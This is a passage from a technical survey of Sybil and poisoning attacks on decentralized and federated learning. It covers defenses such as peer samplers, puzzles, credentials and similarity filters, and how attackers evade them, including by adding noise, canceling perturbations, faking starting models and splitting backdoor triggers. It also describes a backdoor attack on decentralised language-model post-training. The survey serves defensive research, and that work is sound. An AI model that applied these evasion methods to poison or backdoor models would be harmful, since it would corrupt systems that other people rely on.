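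Hopper gives old observations less weight by halving all counts whenever its memory fills up. If the counts in the example had been 100 instead of 10,000 when the flood began, they would have grown to 200 and 1,100, a clear difference. Hopper recovered from the delayed attack within a few hundred rounds, but it didn't restore uniform sampling when there were many attackers.

| Protocol | Attackers' share of the network | Attackers' share of views |
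|---|---|---|
| BRAHMS | 26% | 77% |
| BASALT | Above 24% | Above 90% |
| AUPE without trusted nodes | 26% | 46% |
| Hopper | 20% | 26% |
| Hopper | 30% | 47% |
| Hopper | 40% | 70% |

The Hopper figures come from a smaller network and the delayed attack, so they aren't directly comparable with the others, but they show how much RPEL would lose without a perfect sampler. With 30% attackers, a truly random sample of 15 has a 5% chance of a breach. That chance rises to about 41% if a node draws from views that are 47% attackers. Mukam and colleagues have not tested Hopper with a learning algorithm and leave that for future work.

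Protocols that give some nodes a special role can be easier to capture. Elevator connects a few hubs to every node so that models spread quickly. Legheraba, Rachdi and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, found that coordinated attackers who made up 2% of the network could take over all the hubs. With LIFT, nodes replace the hubs with randomly chosen ones, which worked when attackers made up as much as 10% of the network. But every node computes the new hubs from the identifiers of the old ones, so attackers who hold all the old hubs may be able to try different combinations of identifiers in advance and use one that favors them.

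### Adjusting the filter to the sample

BASALT limits the average share of attackers in a view, but an aggregation rule needs a limit that holds in every round. Suppose a node has 15 peers, and on average 20% of them are attackers. A rule that can handle three attackers covers the average, but the node draws four or more in 35% of rounds.

*GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by connecting the peer sampler to the aggregation rule. It assumes that attackers flood the sampler and send poisoned models at the same time. The sampler records every address a node has encountered, so attackers gain nothing by announcing the same address repeatedly. Belal and colleagues prove that the attackers' share of a node's view then falls exponentially over time.

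The node uses this result to estimate the current share of attackers and calculate the most attackers its next sample is likely to contain. It passes this number to one of two rules by Gaucher and colleagues, which either clip or discard the models farthest from the node's own. Belal and colleagues calculate the number with a Chernoff bound, an upper limit on the probability of unusually large counts. If a node instead uses exact binomial probabilities and samples 15 peers, it has to allow for ten attackers when their estimated share is 40%, nine at 30%, and seven at 20% to be at least 99% sure of not underestimating their number. As the estimated share falls, the node can keep more of the models it receives, so training speeds up.

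In Belal and colleagues' experiments on uneven data, training with GRANITE still converged with up to 30% attackers, using as few as one-ninth of the connections that the theory behind the aggregation rules requires. The attacks were again untargeted. Belal and colleagues argue that combining BASALT with a robust rule is not enough, because when nodes have few peers, attackers too often exceed the share the rule can tolerate, and poisoned models then spread from node to node until training collapses.

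### When attackers are not a minority

All of these guarantees depend on attackers being a minority of identities, and an attacker who can create identities for free can become the majority. Take a network with 800 honest nodes that each request 15 models per round:

| False identities | Share of the network | Chance of a breach per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 0.42% |
| 400 | 33% | 8.8% |
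| 800 | 50% | 50% |

Beyond 50%, asking more peers makes matters worse, because a larger sample reflects the attackers' majority more reliably.

The peer samplers don't solve this problem. Their hash functions and counters stop an attacker from gaining influence by repeating the same addresses, but each new Sybil has a new address with its own chance of a low hash number. AUPE's rule even favors new addresses, since it readily accepts those a node has rarely seen. In both of their papers, Mukam and colleagues rule out Sybils by assumption, relying on puzzles or similar measures to limit them. El Mrini and colleagues likewise assume that attackers control fewer than half of the nodes.

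In considering Sybils, Auvolat and colleagues treat each internet (IP) address as an identity and point out that uniform sampling would give enormous influence to an organization that owns many addresses. One of the largest internet providers has about 100 million addresses, but they lie in only about 5,700 blocks. BASALT therefore samples from a variety of blocks, so extra addresses in the same block add little influence. This is less effective against a botnet, a collection of hijacked computers whose addresses are scattered across many blocks, although a botnet usually has fewer addresses. The safety of random choice thus depends on how hard it is to obtain identities.

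The need for an honest majority comes from the aggregation rule, not from random choice. FoolsGold doesn't need one, and random requests could supply pairs of similar Sybil updates that a node with fixed neighbors might miss. With 20% Sybils and 15 requests, about 83% of samples contain at least two Sybils. El Mrini and colleagues did not test FoolsGold with random requests, and the combination would leave a node with little history of each peer. In a network of 1,000 nodes, a node that makes 15 requests per round hears from any given peer only about once in 67 rounds. It could compare the models in its current sample, but it would struggle to detect Sybils that vary their updates from round to round.

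## The case for making identities costly or accountable

Krum and the median work only if Sybils are a minority, while FoolsGold and SybilWall work only if the Sybils' updates resemble each other. Tertulino and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls both the number of identities and the content of every update can break either assumption. Limiting identities takes away the attacker's control over their number.

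Suppose ten honest hospitals train on correct records, and ten Sybils train on equally realistic and varied records with every label inverted. A server that sees only the updates can't distinguish this case from one in which the two groups have swapped roles, so any rule that picks the honest group in one case picks the Sybils in the other.

A server with trusted data of its own could judge which updates to trust. FLTrust works this way and tolerates a malicious majority. But Tertulino and colleagues point out that the server would have to hold representative patient records, which hospitals use federated learning to avoid sharing. Without trusted data, the network has to limit how many identities one attacker can have. Douceur argued that only a trusted authority can do this completely, but a network without one can still make each identity require resources to create.

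### A puzzle for every update

SyDeLP, the defense by Mosqueda González and colleagues, charges for each update in computing time. All nodes train one global model, which they read from a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. A group of verifier nodes does the work of a server. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. A training node fetches the global model and its own current puzzle difficulty from the blockchain.
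2. It trains the model on its private data and signs the result.
3. It solves a puzzle and sends the model and the solution to the verifiers.
4. The verifiers discard every model without a valid solution.
5. They apply a Byzantine-tolerant aggregation rule, such as Multi-Krum, and average the models it selects.
6. They lower the difficulty for nodes whose models the rule selected and raise it for the others.
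7. They agree on the next block, which records the new model and the new difficulties.

The puzzle is a verifiable delay function, a calculation that is quick to check but must be done one step at a time, so extra processors don't speed up a single puzzle. The puzzle's input includes the node's public key, its signature on the model and a hash of the latest block, so an attacker can't reuse one solution for several Sybils or solve puzzles before the round begins.

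A machine with 64 processor cores can still solve 64 different puzzles at once. An attacker whose hardware is faster than the slowest honest node's can support even more Sybils, as with the tests Douceur examined.

The difficulty falls with a node's contribution score Φ, which rises by 1 when the rule selects its model and falls by 1 when it doesn't, with a minimum of 0. The node's difficulty is the starting difficulty multiplied by

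$$f(\Phi) = \left(\frac{T - \alpha}{T - 1}\right)^{\Phi}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and α is a security parameter of at least 1.

The discount creates an opening for a patient attacker, who can submit honest models until the puzzles get cheaper and then spend the saved computing power on more Sybils. Mosqueda González and colleagues derived the formula to limit this. If the attacker can solve $P$ full-difficulty puzzles per round, it can build up at most $\alpha P$ Sybils by the end of training. The model is safe as long as this number doesn't exceed β, the number of attackers that the aggregation rule tolerates. A larger α reduces the burden on honest nodes but protects only against weaker attackers, as this example with $T$ = 100 and β = 40 shows:

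| α | Largest tolerable $P$ | Difficulty in the last round for a node selected every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 37% |
| 4 | 10 | 5% |

With α = 2, the attacker starts with 20 Sybils and can add 0.2 per round, reaching 40 in round 100. The protocol can't check an attacker's computing power, so the bound on $P$ remains an assumption.

### What the SyDeLP experiment tested

In the spam-detection experiment, SyDeLP stayed close to its attack-free performance under more types of attack than SybilWall or MAB-RFL did, but not under diverse label flipping. The abstract of an extended version of the paper reports similar success on two datasets with four types of attack.

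The experiment provides little evidence about the puzzles, however. Mosqueda González and colleagues fixed the number of attackers at 33 out of 100 nodes, below the 40 they set Multi-Krum to tolerate, so the results mainly measure how well Multi-Krum works against 33 attackers. They left the blockchain and the patient attack for future work, so the case for the identity limit depends on the proof.

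These settings also disadvantage some honest nodes. Multi-Krum keeps 60 of the 100 models, but 67 nodes are honest, so it rejects at least seven honest models per round even if it catches every attacker. If it rejects the same nodes each time because their data is unusual, their scores stay at 0 and they never get a discount.

### Credentials for hospitals

Tertulino and colleagues instead rely on an authority. Hospitals already need a license to operate, so a licensing board or health ministry can confirm that each participant is a real institution. This authority, called the issuer, checks a hospital's documents and signs a digital credential, with an expiry date, for the hospital's account.

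A blockchain registry accepts only credentials signed by the issuer. In each round, every hospital trains the model, records a short digital fingerprint of its update in the registry, and sends the update directly to the server. The server averages only updates that match a fingerprint from a credentialed hospital. The issuer can revoke a credential at any time.

The proof that this excludes every Sybil rests on four assumptions:

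- The issuer is honest, and nobody has stolen its signing key.
- The digital signatures and fingerprints are secure.
- The blockchain keeps its records intact and eventually includes every valid transaction.
- The server follows the protocol and combines exactly the updates that the registry admitted.

In the training runs, the registry rejected all 15,785 updates that Sybils tried to register. With up to 15 Sybils against ten hospitals, the AUC was 0.873, compared with 0.874 without an attack. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that the design guarantees this result. The runs confirm that the software enforces the rule, but the security of the whole system depends on how hard it is to deceive or corrupt the issuer.

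The fees depend on the blockchain. The estimates below assume ten hospitals, a price of $3,000 per ether (Ethereum's currency), and typical transaction fees for each network. Arbitrum is a rollup, a cheaper network that processes transactions separately and posts compressed records to Ethereum.

| | Ethereum | Arbitrum |
|---|---|---|
| Fees per round | $28 | $0.14 |
| Fees for 100 rounds | $2,812 | $14 |
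| Typical confirmation time on the test network | 10.6 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

Ethereum's fees vary widely. At a twentieth of the assumed fee level, a round would cost $1.41. On a local test machine, registering an update added about 1% to the five seconds a hospital needed for training. These figures exclude the issuer's work in checking the hospitals.

### When the attacker has a credential

A credential confirms that a hospital exists but not that its updates are honest. To measure the damage an insider could do, Tertulino and colleagues had the largest one or two of the ten hospitals invert their own labels from round 10. They compared plain averaging behind the gate with the coordinate-wise median:

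| Hospitals with inverted labels | AUC with averaging | AUC with the median |
|---|---|---|
| The largest | 0.746 | 0.894 |
| The two largest | 0.411 | 0.893 |

The runs behind these averages varied widely. With one dishonest hospital, two of the three runs ended at 0.886 and 0.874, but the third fell to 0.480. Large hospitals can do this much harm because FedAvg gives them more weight.

The median withstood the insiders because they were a minority, and the gate prevented Sybils from turning that minority into a majority. Tertulino and colleagues therefore recommend using both. They did not test insiders who try to cause a specific error or lie about how much data they have, and the gate offers no protection against either.

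An insider can backdoor a model while controlling only part of it. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack on a language model whose sections run on different nodes. The attacker controls one middle section and sees neither the model's input text nor its output text. The attacker prepares a backdoored copy in advance and uses it to insert the backdoor gradually during training. Limiting the attacker to one identity would not prevent this attack.

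### Making Sybils unprofitable

If a network pays its participants, its designers can also try to remove the financial incentive to create Sybils. *Game of Coding*, a 2025 conference paper, analyzes a data collector that asks several nodes for the result of a computation and pays them if it can use their answers. An attacker who wants to be paid must keep its answers close enough to the honest ones for the collector to accept them, but will try to cause as much error as it can within that limit.

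Suppose the collector accepts a set of answers only if the highest and lowest are at most 0.5 apart, and then takes the midpoint between them. If the honest answer is 1.0, one attacker can send 1.5 and move the result to 1.25. Ten Sybils that all send 1.5 get the same result. The paper proves more generally that once both sides play their best strategies, additional Sybils never increase the attacker's payoff. More surprisingly, additional honest nodes don't always help the collector.

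The argument works only if the attacker wants the payment. An attacker who plans to exploit a backdoor later may gladly give it up. The argument also suits computations with one correct answer better than training on unevenly distributed data, where honest nodes send different updates.

### How open networks score participants

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models over the internet with participants they did not select in advance. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a scoring system. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for computing work in its own tokens. Anyone could register to help train Templar-1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

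Gauntlet uses the trusted data that the hospitals lacked, which is possible because the training text is public. A validator, a node that scores the others, measures how much an update reduces the model's loss:

$$\text{score}_p = L(\theta) - L(\theta - \eta\,\Delta_p)$$

Here θ is the current model, $\Delta_p$ is the update from participant $p$, $L$ is the loss on a small sample of text, and η is a small step size. If the loss falls from 3.20 to 3.18, the score is 0.02. Scores varied a lot from round to round, and the validator could test only five participants per round, so it ranked those five against each other and updated each one's long-term rating.

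A participant could earn a good score without doing any work by copying somebody else's update, or by registering several times and sending the same update from each account. Gauntlet therefore gives each participant its own portion of the text to train on. An honest update should reduce the loss more on that portion than on random text, but a copied one shouldn't.

This check requires real training work for each identity, but it doesn't reveal whether two identities belong to the same person. An attacker could train one update on the portions assigned to two Sybils and submit it twice. The attacker would have to do about as much work as two honest participants, but could include poisoned examples in the training. The check could also miss a backdoor, as Sentinel's loss test could.

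In each round, the 15 highest-rated participants shared the weight equally. Lidin and colleagues also scaled all updates to the same size so that no participant could dominate by sending a very large one. They report that this greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious participants. They acknowledge that some malicious behavior may go undetected and that a bad update can do damage before the sender's rating falls. They describe copying and duplicate accounts as problems for any open network, but did not count how often either occurred.

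### Larger networks

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model. It scored roughly as well on standard tests as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data center and released in 2023. Only approved participants could help train two earlier internet-trained models, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of them contributed to the model. The system rejected updates that seemed poor or dishonest, such as suspected copies. But it also capped contributors at 20 per round, so the difference between the two figures isn't a count of attacks.

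Lidin and colleagues count 70 participants over the whole run and call this a lower bound because accounts can change owners. It would be a lower bound if nobody held more than one account at a time, but one owner could have run several of the 70, so the count can't rule out Sybils.

Hardware limited the number of Sybils more effectively. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-center processors. An attacker would need nine accepted accounts to supply more than half of the updates in an average round, and about 72 of these processors if each account did the expected work. That would deter a hobbyist but not a large company or a government.

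In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model of the same name without letting outsiders calculate any of the updates. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Volunteers ran the model to produce the attempts, and a trusted group of computers calculated the updates from them.

Trusted validators recomputed parts of the volunteers' work to confirm that they had run the correct model. This took far less time than producing the answers. The validators chose submissions at random, so volunteers couldn't predict which ones would be checked. They also checked that volunteers hadn't cut their answers short to save computing time or picked only easy problems. A volunteer whose submission failed lost tokens and its place in the network.

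The problems a volunteer received depended on its address, so an attacker could in principle generate many addresses and register only those with convenient problems. The attacker would then regain some of the choice that the check was meant to remove.

Such checks have limits even when they catch poisoned answers. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) reports laboratory tests in which two defenses stopped up to 100% of poisoning attacks on decentralized reinforcement learning. The defenses could not stop attackers from wasting resources with very long answers, because honest answers can be long too.

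### Barriers to joining

All these measures make it harder for honest people to take part, as Werthenbach and Pouwelse warned. In SyDeLP, every newcomer starts with puzzles at full difficulty, and solving them uses computing time that contributes nothing to the model. This is a greater burden for a phone than for an attacker's server.

Gauntlet at least requires work that improves the model, but its payments favor participants with more hardware because it squares scores before dividing the reward. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, a participant with ten processors would earn 100 units by running them as one account but only 10 in total by running them as ten. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule to encourage a few strong participants over many weak ones. It discourages Sybils who want money, but an honest person with one processor would earn only a hundredth as much as someone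 running ten as one account, while doing a tenth of the work.

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), from another Bittensor project, reports that an earlier system encouraged participants to keep their models to themselves because it gave the entire reward to the best model. Its replacement pays in proportion to the work done. This is fairer to small participants but does less to discourage Sybils, because splitting one machine into ten accounts doesn't change the total payment.

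Credentials also exclude people who have no authority to vouch for them. Credentials suit hospitals, which an authority already licenses, and Tertulino and colleagues limit their conclusion to networks of licensed institutions. Volunteers who train a model on their phones have no such authority, and creating one would mean collecting proof of identity from every volunteer.

### The return of a central authority

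Most of these systems reintroduce a central party, which decentralized learning is meant to avoid. In the hospital network, a careless or corrupt issuer could admit Sybils by giving credentials to fictitious hospitals. The blockchain would not prevent this, but it would publicly record who received a credential.

Tertulino and colleagues also concede that ordinary digital certificates, checked by the server, would exclude Sybils just as well with almost no overhead. The blockchain is useful only if the hospitals don't want to trust whoever runs that server. Even with the blockchain, one server still combines the updates. The researchers suggest that nodes that train by gossip could use the same registry, but haven't tested this.

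INTELLECT-2 relies on central services to invite volunteers and assign their work. Jaghouar and colleagues describe this as a weakness and plan to replace the services with a peer-to-peer system. Templar-1B had several validators, and each had to deposit tokens that it could lose for dishonest behavior. For simplicity, though, the validator with the largest deposit chose which participants' updates entered the model. A wealthy attacker could try to become that validator instead of creating Sybils.

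Control over Bittensor became publicly disputed in 2026, when Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left the network. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, the company's founder accused a Bittensor co-founder of having far more control than the network's public image suggested. He alleged, among other things, that the company's projects had lost their token payments. BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation of these claims.

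## Are Sybil updates more alike than honest ones?

A network that can't limit identities has to judge its participants by the updates they send. To do this, FoolsGold and SybilWall assume that Sybils' updates are more alike than honest nodes' updates. This assumption can fail if honest nodes send very similar updates, or if the attacker makes the Sybils' updates differ.

### How alike honest updates are

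Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with ten honest nodes that trained on digits or faces and five Sybils that tried to make the model classify one class as another. The honest nodes' data ranged from a single class per node to a uniform sample of all ten classes, with three mixtures of the two in between. The Sybils' data varied in the same way, so a Sybil with a uniform sample had only 10% of its examples mislabeled.

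Fung and colleagues tried all 25 combinations on each dataset and report a maximum attack score below 1%, although one of the 25 results for faces is 1.2%. Even with uniform data, training on small random batches made the honest nodes' histories differ, while the mislabeled examples gave the Sybils' histories something in common.

FoolsGold's rescaling step helps explain this result, because the Sybils only have to be clearly more alike than the honest nodes. Holding more varied data was also the only thing the Sybils in this test did to look different.

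The nodes in the test sent the gradient of one small batch per round, which contains a lot of random variation. The result might not hold for FedAvg, where a node takes several training steps before sending an update. Fung and colleagues saw little difference between the two methods, but they compared them only with one class per node, where honest updates differ most.

*On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) reports that after a few rounds of FedAvg, the average similarity between the updates of 50 nodes was close to zero on every task. Such low similarity would suit FoolsGold, but FoolsGold scores each node by its closest match, and some pairs may be much more alike than the average. FoolsGold can also compare sums of updates over many rounds, which may be more alike than the updates of a single round.

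### Why whole models are more alike

SybilWall compares whole models, and the part that honest nodes share makes these look more alike than updates. Suppose two honest models share a part of length $M$, and each also has a part of its own, of length $u$. If these parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared part, the similarity of the models is

$$h = \frac{M^2}{M^2 + u^2}$$

If the shared part is ten times as long as the individual parts, the similarity is 100/101, or 0.99.

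In a real network, honest nodes also start each round from different mixtures of models, which makes $u$ larger and $h$ smaller. But they keep averaging with their neighbors, which pulls their models back together.

### How much noise a Sybil needs

An attacker can make Sybils look different from one another by adding random noise to each one's update. A simple, idealized calculation gives the amount of noise required, but it is not a published result.

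Suppose all Sybils want to push the model in the same direction, and the poisoned update has length 1. Each Sybil adds its own random vector of length $r$. With thousands of parameters, independent random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the poisoned update. The product of two Sybils' updates is therefore about 1, and each has a length of $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$, so their similarity is

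$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{1 + r^2}$$

If honest nodes have a similarity of $h$, the Sybils become less alike than the honest nodes when

$$r^2 > \frac{1}{h} - 1$$

FoolsGold starts giving the Sybils weight before that point, because a node gets some weight if its score is above about 38% of the highest score. If every honest node's highest similarity is $h$, the Sybils get some weight once their similarity falls below 1 − 0.38(1 − $h$).

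| Honest similarity $h$ | Noise at which Sybils start to get weight | Noise at which Sybils are less alike than honest nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.72 | 3.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The noise values are multiples of the length of the part the Sybils share, which for SybilWall is a whole model. In the example with $h$ = 0.99, noise of 0.10 is as long as an honest node's individual part. A Sybil's model therefore only has to differ from the shared poisoned model about as much as an honest model differs from the part the honest nodes share.

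Fung and colleagues argue that less similar updates make a weaker attack. The arithmetic agrees, but the loss is small. Noise at right angles to the poisoned update doesn't reduce its push, but it makes the whole update longer. If the attacker has to keep the update at its original length, the push shrinks to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

Each Sybil keeps a fraction of its original push equal to the square root of the Sybils' similarity. At a similarity of 0.10, that fraction is 32%, so the attacker needs about three times as many Sybils. The noise also partly cancels when the updates are added together. For 25 Sybils with $r$ = 3, the pushes add up to 25 and the noise to only about 15.

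### Noise that lasts

FoolsGold's update history reduces noise that changes every round. Over $T$ rounds, the poisoned updates add up to a length of $T$, while independent noise adds up to only about $r\sqrt{T}$. The $r^2$ in the similarity formula therefore becomes $r^2/T$:

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{1 + r^2/T}$$

With $r$ = 3, two Sybils that draw fresh noise every round have a similarity of 0.10 after one round and 0.85 after 50. But if each Sybil draws its noise once and repeats it every round, the noise grows as fast as the poison and the similarity stays at 0.10. The history therefore does not protect against fixed noise, which is no harder for an attacker to produce than fresh noise.

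Comparing histories can also make honest nodes look more alike. Suppose they all move in the same direction on average, and random batches reduce their similarity in any one round to 0.05. By the same formula, their histories have a similarity of about 0.72 after 50 rounds. Differences caused by the nodes' data don't fade this way, so the effect should be strongest when the data is distributed evenly across nodes.

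### Perturbations that cancel out

Fung and colleagues devised an attack in which the noise doesn't weaken the poison at all. One Sybil adds a vector ζ to its update and another subtracts it:

$$v_1 = a_1 + \zeta, \qquad v_2 = a_2 - \zeta$$

When the server adds the updates, ζ cancels out. For example, if both poisoned updates are (1, 0) and ζ is (0, 2), the Sybils send (1, 2) and (1, −2). The similarity of these vectors is −0.6, but they add up to (2, 0), as they would without ζ. A larger group can use several pairs, each with its own ζ at right angles to the others.

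On the digit data, the attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all parameters. It failed, with an attack score near zero, when FoolsGold compared only the most important 10% or fewer. At about 1%, accuracy began to fall because honest nodes also looked alike on so few parameters. Weighting parameters by importance, without discarding any, worked about as well as the best cut-off.

The digits suit this filter because their black backgrounds leave many parameters with no effect. But the filter removes perturbations only from parameters it ignores, and a pair of Sybils could also perturb important ones. ζ would still cancel out when the server adds the two updates, as long as both Sybils had the same weight.

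The Sybils' perturbations are harder to cancel without a server, because both Sybils' models have to enter the same average. An honest node with only one Sybil neighbor receives the poison along with that Sybil's perturbation, and the perturbation can cancel only later, when the node's model mixes with others.

### Poisoning only when it is safe

Sybils can also calculate how suspicious they look. In another test by Fung and colleagues, two Sybils tracked the similarity of their own histories and sent poisoned updates only when that similarity was below a threshold $M$. The Sybils also used canceling perturbations, and the server gave more weight to important parameters.

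FoolsGold detected the Sybils when the threshold $M$ was above 0.27. At lower thresholds it missed them, but they could send poison in fewer rounds. If they sent it in only a quarter of the rounds, the attacker needed four Sybils to match the influence of one honest node working against the attack.

Fung and colleagues acknowledge that enough Sybils with a low enough threshold can defeat FoolsGold. In their view, the attacker's main difficulty is choosing the threshold and the number of Sybils without knowing how many honest nodes there are or what data they hold. This is less difficult in decentralized learning, because Sybils there receive their neighbors' individual models and can measure directly how alike honest models are.

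### Ten hospitals and up to 15 Sybils

Tertulino and colleagues tested several defenses against the same Sybils. They divided 546,028 hospital admissions unevenly among ten simulated hospitals (α = 0.5). The share of patients who died ranged from 0.11% to 10.5% across the hospitals. The model was a small neural network with 4,225 parameters.

Two, five, ten or 15 Sybils joined, making up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of the participants. They used one of three strategies:

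- All Sybils sent the same random vector.
- Each Sybil added its own noise to a common random vector. The noise level σ was 0.1, 0.3 or 1, which gives expected similarities of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.50.
- The Sybils trained on real records with inverted labels.

Tertulino and colleagues gave the median, the trimmed mean and Krum the true number of Sybils, as far as each rule allowed, although a real server wouldn't know it. The following AUC values are for ten Sybils, half of all participants:

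| Sybils' strategy | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random vector | 0.500 | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.500 | Not tested | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 0.500 | Not tested | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| Noise, σ = 1 | 0.792 | 0.790 | 0.897 | Failed |
| Inverted labels | 0.186 | 0.191 | 0.113 | 0.892 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all worked while Sybils were a minority. Against five Sybils that inverted their labels, they gave AUCs of 0.883, 0.879 and 0.889 respectively. Shortening oversized updates to the median length worked against up to ten Sybils with identical random vectors, at an AUC of 0.880. With 15, the median length was a Sybil's, and the AUC fell to 0.435. This defense didn't help against inverted labels, because those updates had ordinary lengths.

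FoolsGold was the only rule that withstood identical Sybils at every share of the participants. But when five of the 15 participants were Sybils that used noise with σ = 1, its AUC fell to 0.464, even though the Sybils were a minority and the other robust rules coped well. The Sybils had about a third of the total weight when the attack began, as they would under equal weighting, and all of it by round 26.

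If the Sybils' similarity stayed at 0.50, FoolsGold's formula would give a hospital zero weight only when the similarity between its history and another hospital's exceeded about 0.81. Tertulino and colleagues note that the hospitals' updates share the same clinical signal. This signal builds up in the histories, which would explain why FoolsGold got worse over time.

The paper doesn't specify whether the Sybils drew new noise every round. If they had added new noise to the same common vector each round, the similarity of their histories should have risen to about 0.94 within 16 rounds, and FoolsGold should have caught them. FoolsGold's failure to do so suggests that the noise was fixed or that the common vector changed as well.

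Noise has the opposite effect on Krum. The distance between identical Sybil updates is zero, so Krum selects one of them once there are enough. With noise of σ = 0.1, two Sybil updates are still almost parallel, but with 4,225 parameters they are about 9 units apart. That was evidently farther apart than the honest updates were, so Krum chose a hospital's update. An attacker who knows which defense the server uses can pick the noise level that defeats it.

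These tests don't show how well noise would work in a targeted attack. The random vectors were far longer than honest updates and were meant to damage the whole model. The Sybils with inverted labels sent updates of realistic length but added no noise to them. Tertulino and colleagues repeated each test only three to five times.

### Inventing a starting model

SybilWall could compare updates instead of whole models, which are highly similar to one another. According to Werthenbach and Pouwelse, this might even catch Sybils that each train from a different mixture of models, because their shared poisoned data would push all their models in the same direction.

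But neighbors would have to rely on each node to report its own starting model, and a Sybil can lie about it. Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe the attack as follows:

1. The Sybil trains on poisoned data and obtains a malicious model, $m_s$.
2. It invents a starting model, $m_r$.
3. It reports the update as $g = m_s - m_r$.

Suppose two Sybils both send the malicious model (4, 4), but one claims to have started from (4, 0) and the other from (0, 4). Their apparent updates are then (0, 4) and (4, 0), which have a similarity of 0. Both Sybils still contribute the same model to their neighbors' averages. Unlike adding noise, this method doesn't alter the poisoned model.

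A node could prove its starting model by sharing its training data, but that would defeat the purpose of decentralized learning. Werthenbach and Pouwelse also consider having all nodes agree on a common starting model by repeatedly averaging their models with their neighbors' models. The method they cite works only if every node is honest during the averaging, which they consider unrealistic. They leave a secure method to future work.

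SybilWall therefore compares whole models, which a Sybil can't misrepresent without changing what it contributes. But honest models are already so alike that a little noise may hide a Sybil.

### Splitting a backdoor among Sybils

In a distributed backdoor attack, the attacker divides a trigger pattern into pieces and gives each Sybil one piece to add to its training images. The attacker wants the finished model to respond to the whole pattern. Because the Sybils train on different images, their updates might be less alike. Fung and colleagues list this attack among those that FoolsGold doesn't defend against well.

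The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, according to *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of 19 studies of distributed and coordinated backdoors. The original study tested FoolsGold against four attackers who each used one piece of the trigger and against one attacker who used the whole trigger, so the number of attackers changed along with the trigger. None of the 19 studies compares a divided trigger with a whole one used by the same number of attackers.

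FoolsGold can't detect a lone attacker by similarity, so the useful comparison is between four attackers who each use the whole trigger and four who each use one piece of it. If FoolsGold gives the first group no weight and the second group some, dividing the trigger helps the Sybils evade detection.

Lian and colleagues ran this kind of comparison, though not with FoolsGold. The server picked ten of their 100 nodes at random in each round. Adding attackers raised the backdoor's success rate by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the researchers allowed equal tuning of training for the split-trigger and whole-trigger attacks. The defenses they tested, including Multi-Krum, filtered out both kinds of update about equally.

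In models trained on the pieces, the most effective single piece typically worked 86% as well as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. The Sybils were therefore teaching the model several partly separate backdoors with the same target class. Their updates might still be alike because of the shared target, but Lian and colleagues do not report how similar the updates were.

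Random selection makes detection harder in either case. With four attackers among 100 nodes and ten nodes per round, two or more attackers appear together in only about 5% of rounds, so a server that compares only the current participants would rarely have two attackers to compare. It would also have to store the histories of absent nodes and compare against those.

*Technical Report* (2022) tests a different coordinated backdoor attack, in which the attackers first estimate the make-up of all participants' data. Under FoolsGold, their backdoor usually reached a higher success rate than the baseline attack and kept it in later rounds. This evidence is limited to one attack in one setting and includes no measurements of how similar the attackers' updates were.

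The spam-detection experiment by Mosqueda González and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because SybilWall performed poorly there even against identical Sybils.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could test this directly with the similarity scores that the defense uses. For every round, they could report each node's highest similarity to any other node, separately for Sybils and honest nodes. Most studies report only accuracy and attack success, which makes it hard to tell whether a defense failed because Sybil updates differed from one another or because honest updates were alike.

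The test should use a targeted attack with realistic update lengths and gradually increase the Sybils' noise. It should include both fixed and changing noise, since the history should help only against changing noise. Standard attacks are often too easy for a similarity test to detect. In inner product manipulation, for example, every attacker sends the same negative multiple of the honest average. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) includes this attack among the five it uses to compare eight aggregation rules.

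For decentralized learning, researchers would also have to drop the assumption that the attacker trains only one model per round. Each Sybil could train from the models its own neighbors send, as an honest node does. Comparing the Sybils' models, and then their true updates, would show how much of the similarity comes from shared poisoned data and how much from a shared starting point.

Finally, experiments should vary the number of Sybils along with the noise. The arithmetic predicts that by doubling the number of Sybils, an attacker can reduce their similarity to 0.25 while keeping the same total push. If the attacker actually needs many more Sybils than that, Fung and colleagues are right that disguising Sybils seriously weakens the attack.

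## Does gossip help honest nodes more than attackers?

A node can detect that Sybils' updates are alike only if it receives more than one of them. Gossip makes this more likely, but it also gives poisoned updates a way to spread. Much depends on whether the gossip carries models or evidence. Each node averages the models it receives, so a poisoned model affects every node downstream. Evidence, such as SybilWall's histories, only changes how much weight a node gives its neighbors.

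### Poison on a ring of six nodes

In this example, six nodes form a ring, and an attacker controls one of them. In each round, every node averages its model with those of its two neighbors, weighting all three equally. For some parameter, the honest value is 0 and the poisoned value is 1. The example leaves out training for now.

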